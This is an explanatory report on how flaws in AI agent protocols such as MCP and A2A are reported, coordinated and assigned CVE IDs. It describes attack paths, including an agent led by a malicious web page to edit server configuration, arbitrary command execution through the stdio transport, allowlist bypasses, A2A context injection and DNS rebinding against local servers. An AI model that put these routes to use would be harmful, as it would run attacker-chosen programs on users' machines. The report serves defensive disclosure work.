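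These arguments work best for software on a developer's own computer. Most of Hirschberg's examples, and the consent rule, concern such software. GPT Researcher and LangFlow exposed the configuration through a web page, on a machine the user did not own. Asking for approval is useless there, because the person who clicks "approve" may be the attacker. Defenders of the design can fairly reply that no web developer should pass a stranger's text to any function that starts programs, with or without MCP.

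Hirschberg also concedes that AI agents have weakened the assumption behind all these tools that a human reviews the file before the software acts on it. An agent that reads a malicious web page can write the file itself. Hirschberg considers this a problem for every developer tool and would not single out MCP.

### What the security policy covers

Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic added a warning to `SECURITY.md`, the security policy in the project's code repository, that developers should use stdio adapters with caution, but it did not change the code. OX told VentureBeat that the change "didn't fix anything", while Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called it a meaningful step. The maintainers were blunter in their meeting notes of 31 March, writing "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution". OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish. Anthropic did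 not object, and OX published on 15 April.

The Model Context Protocol project now states its trust model more fully. Under its *Security Policy*, the project accepts reports of protocol-level vulnerabilities, login and authorisation bypasses, injection bugs, leaked tokens and escapes from a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach). The longer `SECURITY.md` lists behaviours that the maintainers consider intentional and will not treat as vulnerabilities. Attacks between a stdio client and its server are among the most common of these.

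The maintainers exclude reports in which a malicious client or server can only crash, hang or exhaust the other's resources, because the two may run with equivalent privileges on one machine. A malicious server can already run its code because the client has started it, and a malicious client already controls any server process it launches. Such a report stays in scope if an attacker can reach the same SDK code through a remote transport, or if the flaw leads to a sandbox escape. Operators who run servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves, because "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox."

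The rule is clear, but it deals with a malicious client or server after the server has started. In OX's web cases, the attacker was a third party who chose what to start. The exception for remote transports probably doesn't help, since a website's settings page is not an MCP transport. A developer could agree with the whole passage on stdio and still build a form that lets visitors enter a command.

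### What each remedy would change

OX Security proposed manifest-only execution, in which the SDK would start only servers described in a manifest prepared in advance. In one version it describes, the developer defines the permitted commands and the user picks one. This would have stopped a stranger from typing a command into GPT Researcher. It would protect a code editor less, because an agent that can edit the configuration might also be able to edit the manifest, unless the host protected it.

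Requiring a manifest would create work for people who currently do nothing wrong. A developer who writes a small server for personal use would first have to describe it in a manifest, and any product that lets customers add their own servers would need a new way to approve those servers. The maintainers would have to build and support the feature in ten official SDKs.

A command allowlist would be easier to add, but OX's research gives a reason to doubt it would work. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already permitted only certain commands and removed special characters from the input. OX got past this in one step by using a permitted program that can run other commands, and took this as proof that filtering in each product cannot make up for an unsafe design. An allowlist in the SDK would have the same problem. Many MCP servers are Python scripts or packages that a general-purpose launcher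 downloads and runs, and OX's example of correct use starts Python. Allowing Python would still let an attacker who also controls the arguments do almost anything, while excluding it would break many legitimate servers.

Some developers still consider an allowlist worthwhile. llmist's *MCP Security* describes one in a client library, which shows that a library can restrict stdio without a change to the protocol. An allowlist makes attacks harder, and it suits a company that uses a few known servers much better than a public SDK whose users could be running any server.

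OX's most modest suggestion was a "dangerous mode" setting that a developer would have to switch on before the SDK would run an arbitrary command. The setting would block no attacks once it was on, but it would serve to alert developers to the risk as they wrote the code, which OX says nothing in the SDK does now. An SDK cannot tell whether text came from the developer or from a visitor, so the setting would have to cover every command outside a predefined list. Existing programs would fail after an update until someone added one line. Many developers would probably copy that line from an example without thinking, but some would stop and check.

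Hirschberg suggests borrowing from direnv, a tool that loads settings when a developer enters a folder. Direnv records a fingerprint of the approved file and requires approval again after any edit. If MCP hosts did the same, any change an agent made to the configuration would trigger a new prompt. This would be useful in code editors, though it would add some clicks. For web products, Cantina recommends a catalogue of approved servers, where the user selects an entry and the platform looks up the command internally. Each product would have to build its own catalogue, but nothing would change for anyone else.

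### Testing the trust assumption

A maintainer who replies that a reported behaviour is intended is assuming something about who can be trusted. The stdio dispute suggests four questions to ask about that assumption before closing the report.

Whether intended behaviour is a vulnerability depends partly on whether anyone has documented the security boundary, because developers can't respect a boundary that nobody has described. MCP's transport specification states that the client launches the server as a subprocess, and the project's security guidance lists arbitrary code execution among the risks of local servers. The specific caution about stdio adapters appeared only after OX's report, too late for products that people had already built. The specification described the mechanism adequately, but developers had to work out for themselves that nobody untrusted should ever choose the command.

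Whether intended behaviour is a vulnerability depends partly on whether real deployments meet the assumption behind the design. LangFlow's developers intended it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet. An assumption can also become false as the users change. Bucknall and colleagues recall that the early internet relied on trust within a small academic community, until a self-replicating program released by a graduate student disabled over 6,000 computers in 1988. For MCP, OX has shown that a good number of products break the assumption, but not what proportion do, because its researchers looked for products that might be vulnerable.

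Whether the safe use of stdio is the default depends on the software around it. Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server, which Hirschberg rates as a medium-strength protection, better than several other developer tools offer. But the hosts provide that protection, not the SDK. A developer who uses the SDK in a web service makes the same function call whether the command is fixed in the code or supplied by a visitor, and gets no warning. Anthropic's description of the design as a secure default is hard to accept in this case.

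One consideration is who can fix the problem most easily. Only the application's developer knows where a command came from, and the developer can often solve the problem by not accepting commands from users. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* considers it fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests. It also notes that the number of successful attacks shows how many developers are failing. Even if the fix is easy for one team, the total effort is large when hundreds of teams must each discover that they need it.

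Security changes become harder to adopt the longer they are delayed. Bucknall and colleagues note that people who are used to the price of an insecure system may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had the secure system been the only option. A mandatory setting would have required very little work in November 2024, when no one had any MCP code to update.

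The answers support Anthropic's view that the behaviour is not itself a vulnerability. Stdio is meant to start the configured program, and the vulnerabilities were in products that let the wrong people configure it. But the answers also support OX's view that something should change. A maintainer can reject a report as a vulnerability and still accept it as a request for a safer default, and a warning or an explicit setting in the SDKs would have been a reasonable response to OX's report.

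### Recording a refusal

A refused report normally produces no patch, advisory or CVE ID for the behaviour itself, so the usual tools will not flag it. The risk remains, and the developers who now have to manage it are often the last to learn of it. In this case, LangChain told OX that application authors must validate untrusted input, and FastMCP replied that stdio starts a subprocess by design. Both answers passed responsibility to developers further down the chain, and they are useful only if those developers read them.

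The lack of a clear record causes confusion. llmist describes one of the CVE IDs as covering four official MCP SDKs, but OX lists that ID against LiteLLM, which has released a fix. Someone who relied on the ID could update LiteLLM and conclude that the underlying behaviour was gone.

A good record would state the behaviour, the people and inputs assumed to be trustworthy, what can happen if that assumption is wrong, and what developers must do about it. The record for stdio could be very short: anyone who chooses the command can run programs with the client's privileges. Developers should therefore not take the command or its arguments from web requests, model output or files that an agent can edit. They should let users choose from servers the developers have already approved, and run those servers in a sandbox. The record should also give the date of the decision, the reason for it, and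 the evidence that would reopen it, such as proof that an attacker can reach the same code through a remote transport.

The placement of the warning matters as much as its wording. People read a security policy when they are about to report something, and a developer adding MCP to a product may never open it. The warning should also appear in the SDK's documentation for the function that starts a server, and in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers and server operators. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* is a useful example. Vault is a product for storing passwords and keys, and the page lists the threats that its MCP server does not address alongside advice on running the server safely. Readers who learn that HashiCorp excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model can immediately see what precautions they can still take.

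MCP's Security Interest Group could keep such records current. According to Model Context Protocol, the group maintains a shared view of the protocol's attack surfaces. It could review each refusal when a new kind of host appears or when several products fail in the same way. Ten CVE IDs from one trusted behaviour would be a good reason to reconsider the decision.

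## Reporting the flaw and coordinating many implementers

A researcher who has confirmed a vulnerability has to tell the people who can fix it before attackers find out. One email to one company was enough for the photo gallery, but a researcher who finds a flaw in an agent protocol can probably name only some of the people who need to know.

### Filing the report

The MCP project takes vulnerability reports through GitHub's Security Advisories feature. It has turned on private reporting for the repositories of the specification and every official SDK, and it asks researchers not to use public issues, discussions or pull requests. Reports of a flaw that passes the full-compliance test belong in the specification's repository, while reports of a fault in the Python library belong in the Python SDK's. The repository of reference servers takes no vulnerability reports because the project regards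 those servers as teaching examples. A researcher who traces a weakness in one of them to an SDK should report it to that SDK.

Researchers report faults in other people's software to whoever publishes it, if they can find an address. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) defines security.txt, a text file that an organisation puts at a fixed place on its website to give its security contact. The operator of a remote MCP server can publish one in a few minutes, but the file is less useful to a developer who distributes a stdio server as a package and has no website.

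The Model Context Protocol Python SDK's policy is typical in requesting a description of the vulnerability, the steps to reproduce it, its potential impact and, optionally, a suggested fix. A report about a protocol needs three more things.

A vulnerability report should state which revisions have the flaw and quote the relevant sentences of the specification. A weakness in how servers retain state from earlier requests might affect the November 2025 revision of MCP but not the July 2026 one, which no longer allows servers to rely on that state. The older revision still matters if people are running it.

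A vulnerability report should show whether other implementations have the same flaw. The researcher can repeat the attack on a private copy of a second implementation that shares no code with the first. If the attack works on both, the maintainers know early that patching one implementation will not be enough.

Finally, the report should propose a publication date, because without one the maintainers can postpone the fix indefinitely. Ninety days is the usual starting point, but the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and suppliers work together, normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact a supplier, whether or not a patch exists.

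### What happens after MCP receives a report

The SDK team that receives a report must check whether the other official SDKs have the same problem. Many MCP vulnerabilities come from shared patterns, similar transport code, or behaviour in the specification that several teams implemented in the same way. The receiving team contacts the others, and together they establish which SDKs are vulnerable and how badly. They aim to release all the fixes and advisories at once, because attackers could use the first advisory to target SDKs that have not yet been fixed. If the specification is the cause, the coordinating team raises it with the specification's maintainers.

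This makes the receiving team the coordinator, even if it has no experience of coordination. A volunteer who maintains the Ruby library could have to organise the work of nine other teams. The procedure also covers only the official SDKs. The maintainers of an independent framework such as mcp-use would have to hear about the problem some other way, and the receiving team would have to decide whether to trust them with it.

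The Security Interest Group can help a researcher whose private report has gone to the wrong people or received no reply. Model Context Protocol lists this among the group's duties, along with sending security questions to the team that owns them and working with SDK maintainers on advisories. Anyone can join the group, which meets once a month and does most of its work in an open Discord channel, so a researcher should ask there for a contact without giving details of the flaw. For those details, the project has private channels, which Model Context Protocol limits to designated maintainers and community moderators.

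### How A2A handled the A2ABreak findings

Lotfi and colleagues reported two findings to A2A's maintainers, context injection and multi-hop identity loss, and included proposed repairs. They are still working with the Technical Steering Committee, and this exchange is more productive than the stdio dispute was.

The researchers published their paper, attack traces and formal models while that work was still going on. Keeping context injection secret would have achieved little, because amit-raut's proposed patch had made a version of the problem public in March 2026, and a supplier can add its own ownership check today. Publishing identity loss is harder to justify, because developers cannot fix it on their own. Publication gave them a reason to avoid long chains of agents, but it also gave attackers a worked example. The researchers could reasonably answer that nobody knew when a fix would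 exist, and that companies were deciding in the meantime whether to build on A2A.

### Private groups and public mailing lists

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has handled flaws in widely used protocols for decades, relies much less on secrecy. *Reporting Protocol Vulnerabilities* (2021) announced guidance under which researchers normally take a flaw to a public working group or mailing list, where participants can discuss how to improve the protocol. Researchers can also write to a private address read by the senior participants responsible for security, who may forward the information to public lists, removing the researcher's name on request. The private address helps researchers who don't know where to report a flaw, but it does not create an embargo.

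The IETF acknowledges that it has no formal means of reaching the companies and projects that implement its protocols. A public list can at least reach people whom no coordinator would have thought to invite, but attackers can read it too.

Companies and incident response teams have developed a more private approach. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) for flaws that affect several suppliers. According to HackerOne's summary, the guidelines recommend building processes and relationships in advance, communicating clearly, maintaining trust, limiting the exposure of those at risk, responding quickly if the flaw becomes public early, and using a coordinator where appropriate. CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure likewise suggests that a researcher bring in a coordinator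 when many suppliers are involved.

Every extra person in a private group makes a leak more likely. As an illustration, if each member independently had a 1% chance of revealing the secret, the chance that a group of *n* people kept it would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 people, 61% for 50, and less than 1% for 500. Real leaks are not independent, and some members are much more careful than others. Still, a coordinator could not expect to brief the operators of tens of thousands of MCP servers in secret.

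An embargo is most useful when a few people can protect many users before the flaw becomes public. The maintainers of MCP's SDKs and the makers of the main host applications can do this. When each server's developer must fix the flaw by hand, an embargo delays those developers without helping them.

### OAuth in 2009: thirty companies and one week

OAuth lets a person give one website access to an account on another without handing over the password. In April 2009 its community had to deal with a specification flaw that affected every company offering it. The attack went as follows:

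1. The attacker starts to connect an account at an honest website, which obtains a request token from the service that holds the user's data.
2. The attacker saves the token and sends the victim a link containing it.
3. The link opens the service's real approval page, which names the honest website. The victim approves.
4. The attacker goes back to the honest website with the saved token, completes the connection and gains access to the victim's data.

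Every page the victim saw was genuine. The official advisory, which CGISecurity (2009) reproduced, concluded that a victim could not detect the attack.

*How the OAuth Security Battle Was Won, Open Web Style* (Kirkpatrick, 2009) describes the response. Eran Hammer-Lahav, a Yahoo employee and OAuth's best-known advocate, had heard of a hole in Twitter's new OAuth login. On Friday 17 April, at an industry gathering in California, he realised that the protocol itself was at fault. He telephoned Twitter, which by his account switched the login off within 30 seconds. He and Chris Messina, another OAuth advocate, then began contacting the 30 companies listed as OAuth providers, half of which had people at the event, to ask them to keep quiet until the following Thursday.

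Hammer-Lahav concentrated on the providers because they could not easily close the hole or switch OAuth off, so they needed extra time. Developers whose websites and applications connected to Twitter had no warning and found out when their products stopped working. Many blamed Twitter, which could not explain itself without exposing the other providers.

About fifty people joined a private email list. Within 12 hours they knew there was no simple solution, since a full repair might require changes by both the providers and the applications. Engineers from Yahoo and Google reviewed the plans of small start-ups that had no security staff. Some providers shut down access while they worked, but Yahoo's location service Fire Eagle could be accessed only through OAuth, so switching OAuth off would have closed the service.

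The secret lasted five days, until CNET reported on Wednesday 22 April that OAuth had a security problem, without giving details. That afternoon, in *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth*, Payne (2009) revealed that the companies had agreed not to admit even that a vulnerability existed, and promised the details at midnight. In *OAuth vulnerabilities, and insane partial disclosure people* (2009), the security researcher Dave Aitel mocked the idea of announcing a flaw without describing it and invited his readers to guess what it was. Twitter's shutdown had already shown them which feature to look at. *Guess it's time to wait for OAuth 1.1* (2009) is by a developer who had argued days earlier that OAuth should sign its callback address, which was close to the real problem.

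The advisory came out on 23 April, and almost all the providers had restored OAuth by that weekend. The corrected specification, revision 1.0a, wasn't final until June. By 19 May, the community was on the third draft, and *Updating Ruby OAuth Consumers to 1.0a* (mojodna, 2009) explained what developers had to change.

The embargo worked well for companies on the list but did little for anyone else. *perl-net-oauth* (2009) records that the Linux distribution Fedora updated its Perl library for OAuth only on 15 October, nearly six months after the advisory. In December 2016, the project behind the login software SimpleSAMLphp issued an advisory, *Session fixation attack against the OAuth Request Token approval flow*, because one of the software's modules still had the 2009 flaw.

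Hammer-Lahav doubted that the method would work even a year later, when many more businesses would depend on the providers. He also thought it unsafe to rely on two volunteers, one of whom Yahoo happened to be paying to do the work. People in the community wanted a database of everyone who used such a protocol. Messina asked for concrete suggestions on improving the process, according to *Twitter takes a bullet and we should all say thanks to them* (2009). MCP now has the private channels and assigned roles that OAuth lacked, but it has many more implementers.

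### OAuth in 2025: one flaw in many standards

The second OAuth case involved fewer emergency measures and many more documents. Software can prove its identity to an authorisation server with a signed statement. The statement names its intended recipient, called the audience, so that nobody else can use it. Several standards allowed the audience to be the address of the server's token endpoint, where software collects access tokens, even if the software sent the statement to a different address on that server.

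Software learns these addresses from the server, so a malicious server could give an honest server's token endpoint as its own. The software would then sign a statement meant for the honest server and send it to the attacker, who could use it to impersonate the software and obtain tokens. The attack works only if the software logs in at some address other than the token endpoint, because otherwise it would send the statement directly to the honest server.

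Researchers at the University of Stuttgart found the flaw, and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards built on OAuth, made it public in early 2025. According to IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), four internet standards and two OpenID specifications encouraged or allowed the unsafe audience, as did every standard that takes its login methods from a shared public registry. That last group has no fixed membership, so a coordinator could not have known when they had reached everyone.

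The IETF's text was still a draft in March 2026, more than a year after the disclosure. During that time, a developer who read only the published standards could have built the flaw into a new product. MCP bases its authorisation on OAuth, and its clients often connect to unvetted servers and, through them, to unvetted login services. A weakness that depends on a malicious login service is therefore a more realistic danger for an agent than for a company website with one trusted login partner.

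### Six MCP SDKs, seven months

The DNS rebinding fixes are the best test so far of coordination inside MCP. The attack begins when a developer running an MCP server on a laptop visits a malicious website. The website's domain name at first points to the attacker's machine, which supplies a script. The attacker then changes the domain's address record to point to the laptop. Because the domain name hasn't changed, the browser treats the local server as part of the same website and lets the script send it requests and call its tools.

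A server can stop this by checking two headers that the browser fills in: Host, which gives the name the browser was trying to reach, and Origin, which identifies the website the request came from. MCP already required the Origin check. The Java SDK's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*, quotes the rule that servers "MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections". The flaws were therefore in the implementations, but six of the ten official SDKs had them.

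| SDK | First fixed version | First advisory | Days after the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.24.0 | 2 December 2025 | 0 |
| Python | 1.23.0 | 2 December 2025 | 0 |
| Go | 1.4.0 | 1 April 2026 | 120 |
| Java | 1.0.0 | 7 April 2026 | 126 |
| Rust | 1.4.0 | 29 April 2026 | 148 |
| Ruby | 0.23.0 | 17 July 2026 | 227 |

The TypeScript and Python teams evidently worked together, since their CVE records went online about two minutes apart (OSV, *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol TypeScript SDK*, 2025; MITRE, *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Python SDK*, 2025). Both records described the attack clearly enough for a reader to try it on another SDK. Four months later, GitHub's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Go SDK* (2026) used almost the same words, and OSV's *MCP Java-SDK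 has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* (2026) followed within a week. MCP's present procedure is meant to prevent such gaps between disclosures.

The Rust team released the fixed version of its SDK on 9 April, 20 days before the notice in OSV's *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport* (2026) and 27 days before the SDK's own advisory. During that time, attackers could study the change, while most users had no particular reason to install it. The SDK's advisory, GitHub's *rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport has a DNS rebinding vulnerability* (2026), listed the four earlier advisories from the TypeScript, Python, Go and Java teams. Anyone reading that list could have worked out which official SDKs to examine next, ten weeks before the Ruby SDK's advisory appeared.

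Publishing the first two fixes in December may still have been right. TypeScript and Python are probably the most widely used SDKs, and waiting for the other teams would have left their users exposed. The more serious failure was that four months passed before the next advisory. A coordinator can publish the fixes that are ready and, at the same time, warn users of the other SDKs and give them a temporary defence. In this case, users could have put the server behind a reverse proxy, as the Rust and Java advisories both recommend. A reverse proxy is a program that receives requests first and can reject those with the wrong headers.

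Installing the new version did not protect everyone. According to the TypeScript advisory carried by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL, 2025), protection is automatic only for servers created through one helper function, and developers with their own set-up must add the check themselves. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes similar exceptions for Python. The Rust fix checks the Host header and leaves the Origin header for later. This is enough to block the attack, but a strict reading of the specification also requires the Origin check.

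### Reaching the implementers nobody can name

In all three cases, the people left exposed longest were those outside the group that prepared the fix. Publication is the only way to reach most of them, so the advisory has to be useful to a developer who has never used an official SDK. It should describe a test for the flaw, because a list of fixed version numbers will not help that developer. The test is to send the server a request whose Host header names an unfamiliar website and see whether the server refuses it.

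Coordinators can also announce a date in advance without giving details, so that operators have staff ready. A vague announcement encourages people to look for the flaw, as Aitel's reaction in 2009 shows. The announcement should therefore come shortly before the date and should not reveal which feature is involved. FIRST's draft *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016) treats the release of limited information before a fix as a separate case with its own advice.

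An embargo should end at once if attackers are already using the flaw or somebody has published enough for others to reconstruct the attack, because secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, has long allowed suppliers 90 days to produce a fix but only seven if attackers are exploiting the flaw. For a protocol, an advisory about one implementation may be enough to expose the others. By that measure, the Ruby SDK's flaw had effectively been public since December 2025.

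### Deadlines when a model can find the flaw

A 90-day embargo depends on nobody else finding the same flaw in that time. AI has made rediscovery more likely. Anyone can download a specification, and A2ABreak showed that a model can now search the whole text cheaply. Snyk's *DNS Rebinding Affecting mcp package* (2026) credits three people with finding the Ruby flaw. They may have worked together, and nothing indicates that they used AI, but by then five advisories had described the pattern. A language model can easily check a sixth SDK against them.

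AI also shortens the time between a fix and an attack, because a model can compare the old and new versions of a library and suggest what the change was meant to prevent. The 27 days between the Rust fix and the SDK's advisory would once have been a minor lapse, since few attackers would have read the code, but it is now unwise to assume that so few will.

The same tools create more work for the people who must meet the deadline. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written by AI. A2ABreak checks its own results, but people still had to weed out false findings. Coordinators may therefore take longer to confirm a flaw, even as attackers find it faster.

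In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it kept its 90-day deadline but announced each vulnerability report within about a week of making it. It names the supplier, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The team was concerned about companies that build on other people's code and are slow to pick up fixes, a description that fits much of the MCP ecosystem.

For an agent protocol, an embargo shorter than the usual 90 days is probably better if the official SDKs and main hosts can be ready sooner, because developers who are not told in advance cannot start their repairs until it ends. A flaw that requires new protocol messages may need longer than 90 days, but such a public change is difficult to prepare in secret.

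### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

European law now sets some deadlines that a coordinator cannot negotiate. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the security of software and connected devices. The reporting duties in Article 14 apply from 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. They fall on manufacturers, meaning those who sell such products in the EU under their own name. A company that sells an AI code editor with an MCP client would normally count as a manufacturer.

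A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it learns that an attacker is actively exploiting it. The deadlines are:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with general information about the flaw and any measures users can take
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar early deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

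A flaw that a researcher has found and nobody has exploited doesn't trigger these duties, so an ordinary embargo can continue. But if attackers began exploiting a specification flaw in MCP, every manufacturer that learned of attacks on its own product would have 24 hours to report, whatever the coordinator had agreed. The national team may delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries if the flaw is under coordinated disclosure. An embargo plan should still list the people who will file these reports, because a day is too short to find them.

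The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The Linux Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, probably qualifies as a steward of their SDKs. Under Article 24, a steward must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the product. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Stewards do not face the administrative fines that apply to manufacturers.

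The start date for stewards is less clear. Only Article 14 takes effect in September 2026. Article 24 takes effect with most of the Act on 11 December 2027, so, read literally, the stewards' duty to report begins then. Individual volunteers who contribute to an SDK have no duty to report because they are neither manufacturers nor stewards.

The specifications probably fall outside the Act, because it covers products and a specification is a document. A flaw in MCP's text would enter the reporting system only through the products built from it, possibly as dozens of separate reports about the same mistake.

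## Assigning CVE IDs and severity scores

A mistake in a specification can get one CVE ID, dozens or none. The number depends largely on the CVE Program's rules for numbering authorities (CNAs). The current version of the rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

### Who can assign an ID

Every CNA has a published scope, and the CNA whose scope best fits a vulnerability gets the first chance to assign an ID. For a product, this is usually the supplier. Google, for example, is a CNA and assigns CVE IDs to flaws in its own MCP servers.

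Most SDK maintainers can request CVE IDs from GitHub. GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE* explains that the company can assign them for any open-source project it hosts. CERT/CC and MITRE, the non-profit organisation that administers the CVE programme, can also assign them because both have broad scopes. Maintainers of MCP's official SDKs may also be able to use Anthropic. According to Callahan, in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that includes open-source projects it develops or maintains. Anthropic has donated MCP, but its engineers still help to maintain it, so the SDKs may or may not be within that scope. If two CNAs both claim a flaw and can't agree, the decision goes to the lowest-level Root, the programme's term for a body that supervises CNAs, with authority over both.

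A specification has no obvious CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), because suppliers that act as CNAs usually define their scopes as lists of products. MCP's specification is in a GitHub repository, so a researcher would probably start by asking GitHub for an ID. The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* expressly allowed IDs for standards as well as code. Under the current rules, every record must name at least one product that is or may be affected. These rules still cover flaws that come from a specification, but the record may have to list a vulnerable SDK as the affected product.

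### When the CNA refuses

If the flaw is already public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't answer, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The Root can use a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE. The whole process should take about six days if the Root hears of the refusal immediately.

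The procedure is different while the flaw is still private. If the CNA denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the programme's dispute process. If the CNA accepts that it is one but doesn't want to assign it an ID, a researcher whose organisation is a CNA with a suitable scope can do so. Anyone else can ask a CNA of last resort.

Other CNAs should agree with a supplier that says its product is vulnerable, but no rule tells them to agree with one that says it isn't. If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an ID so that people have a way to discuss the issue. A maintainer's reply that a behaviour is intended therefore doesn't settle whether it gets a CVE ID.

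AI companies that find flaws in other people's software may soon make more of the decisions about assigning CVE IDs. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which they can act as CNAs. A participating company must tell the software's supplier that the supplier can choose its own CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, and nobody has assigned an ID after 72 hours, the company can assign one. It must not do so if attackers could reach the flaw only in installations that are unsupported or have little practical importance. This exception could be hard to apply to a tool like LangFlow, which people put on the public internet against its developers' intentions.

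### How many IDs

The counting rules start from whether developers can fix two problems independently. Separate problems should get separate IDs, but a CNA that isn't sure they are separate should assign only one. Two further rules apply when the same flaw appears in several products:

- Rule 4.2.13 covers code. Products that are vulnerable because they share code must share one ID. Products that don't share the vulnerable code should get different IDs.
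- Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use it, each known vulnerable implementation must get its own ID. If there is no secure way, a single ID must cover them all.

Suppose a protocol lets a server send a file and the path where the client should save it. Three teams write SDKs in Python, Go and Java without sharing code. All three SDKs save the file to whatever path the server sends, so a malicious server can overwrite any file the client can write to. Developers have built 40 products on these SDKs.

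If the specification lets clients choose a different path, a secure implementation is possible, so each of the three SDKs gets its own ID. The 40 products contain the SDKs' vulnerable code, so they share those IDs. When a product's developers install the corrected SDK, their advisory should cite the SDK's ID, because updating a library isn't a new vulnerability.

If the specification says that clients MUST use the server's path, no compliant client can be safe, so one CVE ID covers all three SDKs and all 40 products.

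A small change to the SDKs would make the number of vulnerabilities very different. Suppose the SDKs pass the path to the product, which can check it, instead of saving files themselves. If the developers of all 40 products separately wrote code that saves the file without checking the path, each product has its own vulnerability.

| Where the fault is | CVE IDs |
|---|---|
| Three SDKs fail to make a check that the specification allows | 3 |
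| The specification forbids the check | 1 |
| The SDKs leave the check to the products, and all 40 omit it | 40 |

A CNA that isn't sure whether a secure way exists should assign separate IDs. The rules don't define "secure way", and Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* describes the phrase as unclear. For example, if receiving files were optional in the invented protocol, a team could avoid the flaw by leaving the feature out. If that counts as a secure way, a flaw in an optional feature could almost never get a single ID.

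### KRACK and Rapid Reset

CNAs numbered older protocol flaws in different ways, so past practice doesn't settle the question. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens disclosed KRACK, an attack on the WPA2 standard that protects Wi-Fi networks. An attacker within range interferes as a device joins the network, making it reinstall an encryption key already in use. This resets a counter whose values should never repeat, which may let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. KRACK received ten CVE IDs, each for a different version of the attack, such as one on the key that a whole network shares. Every ID applied to products from many suppliers.

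Rapid Reset, a flaw in the web protocol HTTP/2, lets an attacker overwhelm a server by sending requests and immediately cancelling them. Cancelled requests no longer count towards the server's limit on simultaneous requests, even though it has already started work on them. The flaw received one ID in 2023, CVE-2023-44487, for all affected products. Semgrep contrasts this with CONTINUATION Flood, another HTTP/2 flaw, which received dozens of IDs for individual products and none for the protocol. Neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2, and no single fix repaired either.

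These decisions came before version 4.0 of the rules, which the programme approved in May 2024. Today, KRACK and Rapid Reset would probably each need an ID for every known vulnerable implementation, because both protocols can be implemented securely. A Wi-Fi device can refuse to reinstall a key, and a web server can close connections that cancel too many requests, without breaking the protocol. KRACK might have needed hundreds of IDs under this approach.

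### The IDs that followed the stdio report

OX Security's report on the stdio transport led to CVE IDs for products but none for MCP itself. The company's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 products with IDs, including GPT Researcher, Windsurf and Flowise, and five that had none, including LangFlow and the agent platform Letta. The advisory lists MCP among the rejected reports and names five related IDs from other researchers, including the one for MCP Inspector.

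Assigning a separate CVE ID to each product fits rule 4.2.14, whether or not the SDK is well designed. A product can use the SDK safely, so each product that accepts commands from untrusted users has its own vulnerability. OX Security attributes all of these vulnerabilities to a single root cause, but they still need separate IDs if the products could have avoided them.

The records do not always follow the rule. OX's summary table gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz, two tools for building with AI. The fuller advisory lists Jaaz under CVE-2026-30616, and OpenCVE's *Remote Command Execution via MCP STDIO in Jaaz 1.0.30* (2026) confirms that MITRE published this ID for Jaaz on 15 April. CVE-2026-33224 appears to belong to Bisheng, but the evidence is weak because Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) lists the ID only as a candidate, with a description based on news coverage.

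LiteLLM, a program that gives companies one connection to many AI models, has the opposite problem, with two IDs for overlapping flaws. GitHub published the first, CVE-2026-42271, on 8 May. CIRCL's copy of the record, *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)* (2026), covers two functions for testing an MCP server before saving it, and lists versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7 as affected. MITRE published the second, CVE-2026-30623, on 15 July for a flaw in how LiteLLM creates MCP servers (CVE Program, *CVE-2026-30623*, 2026). However, *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), a notice from LiteLLM's founders, also lists the two test functions under the second ID.

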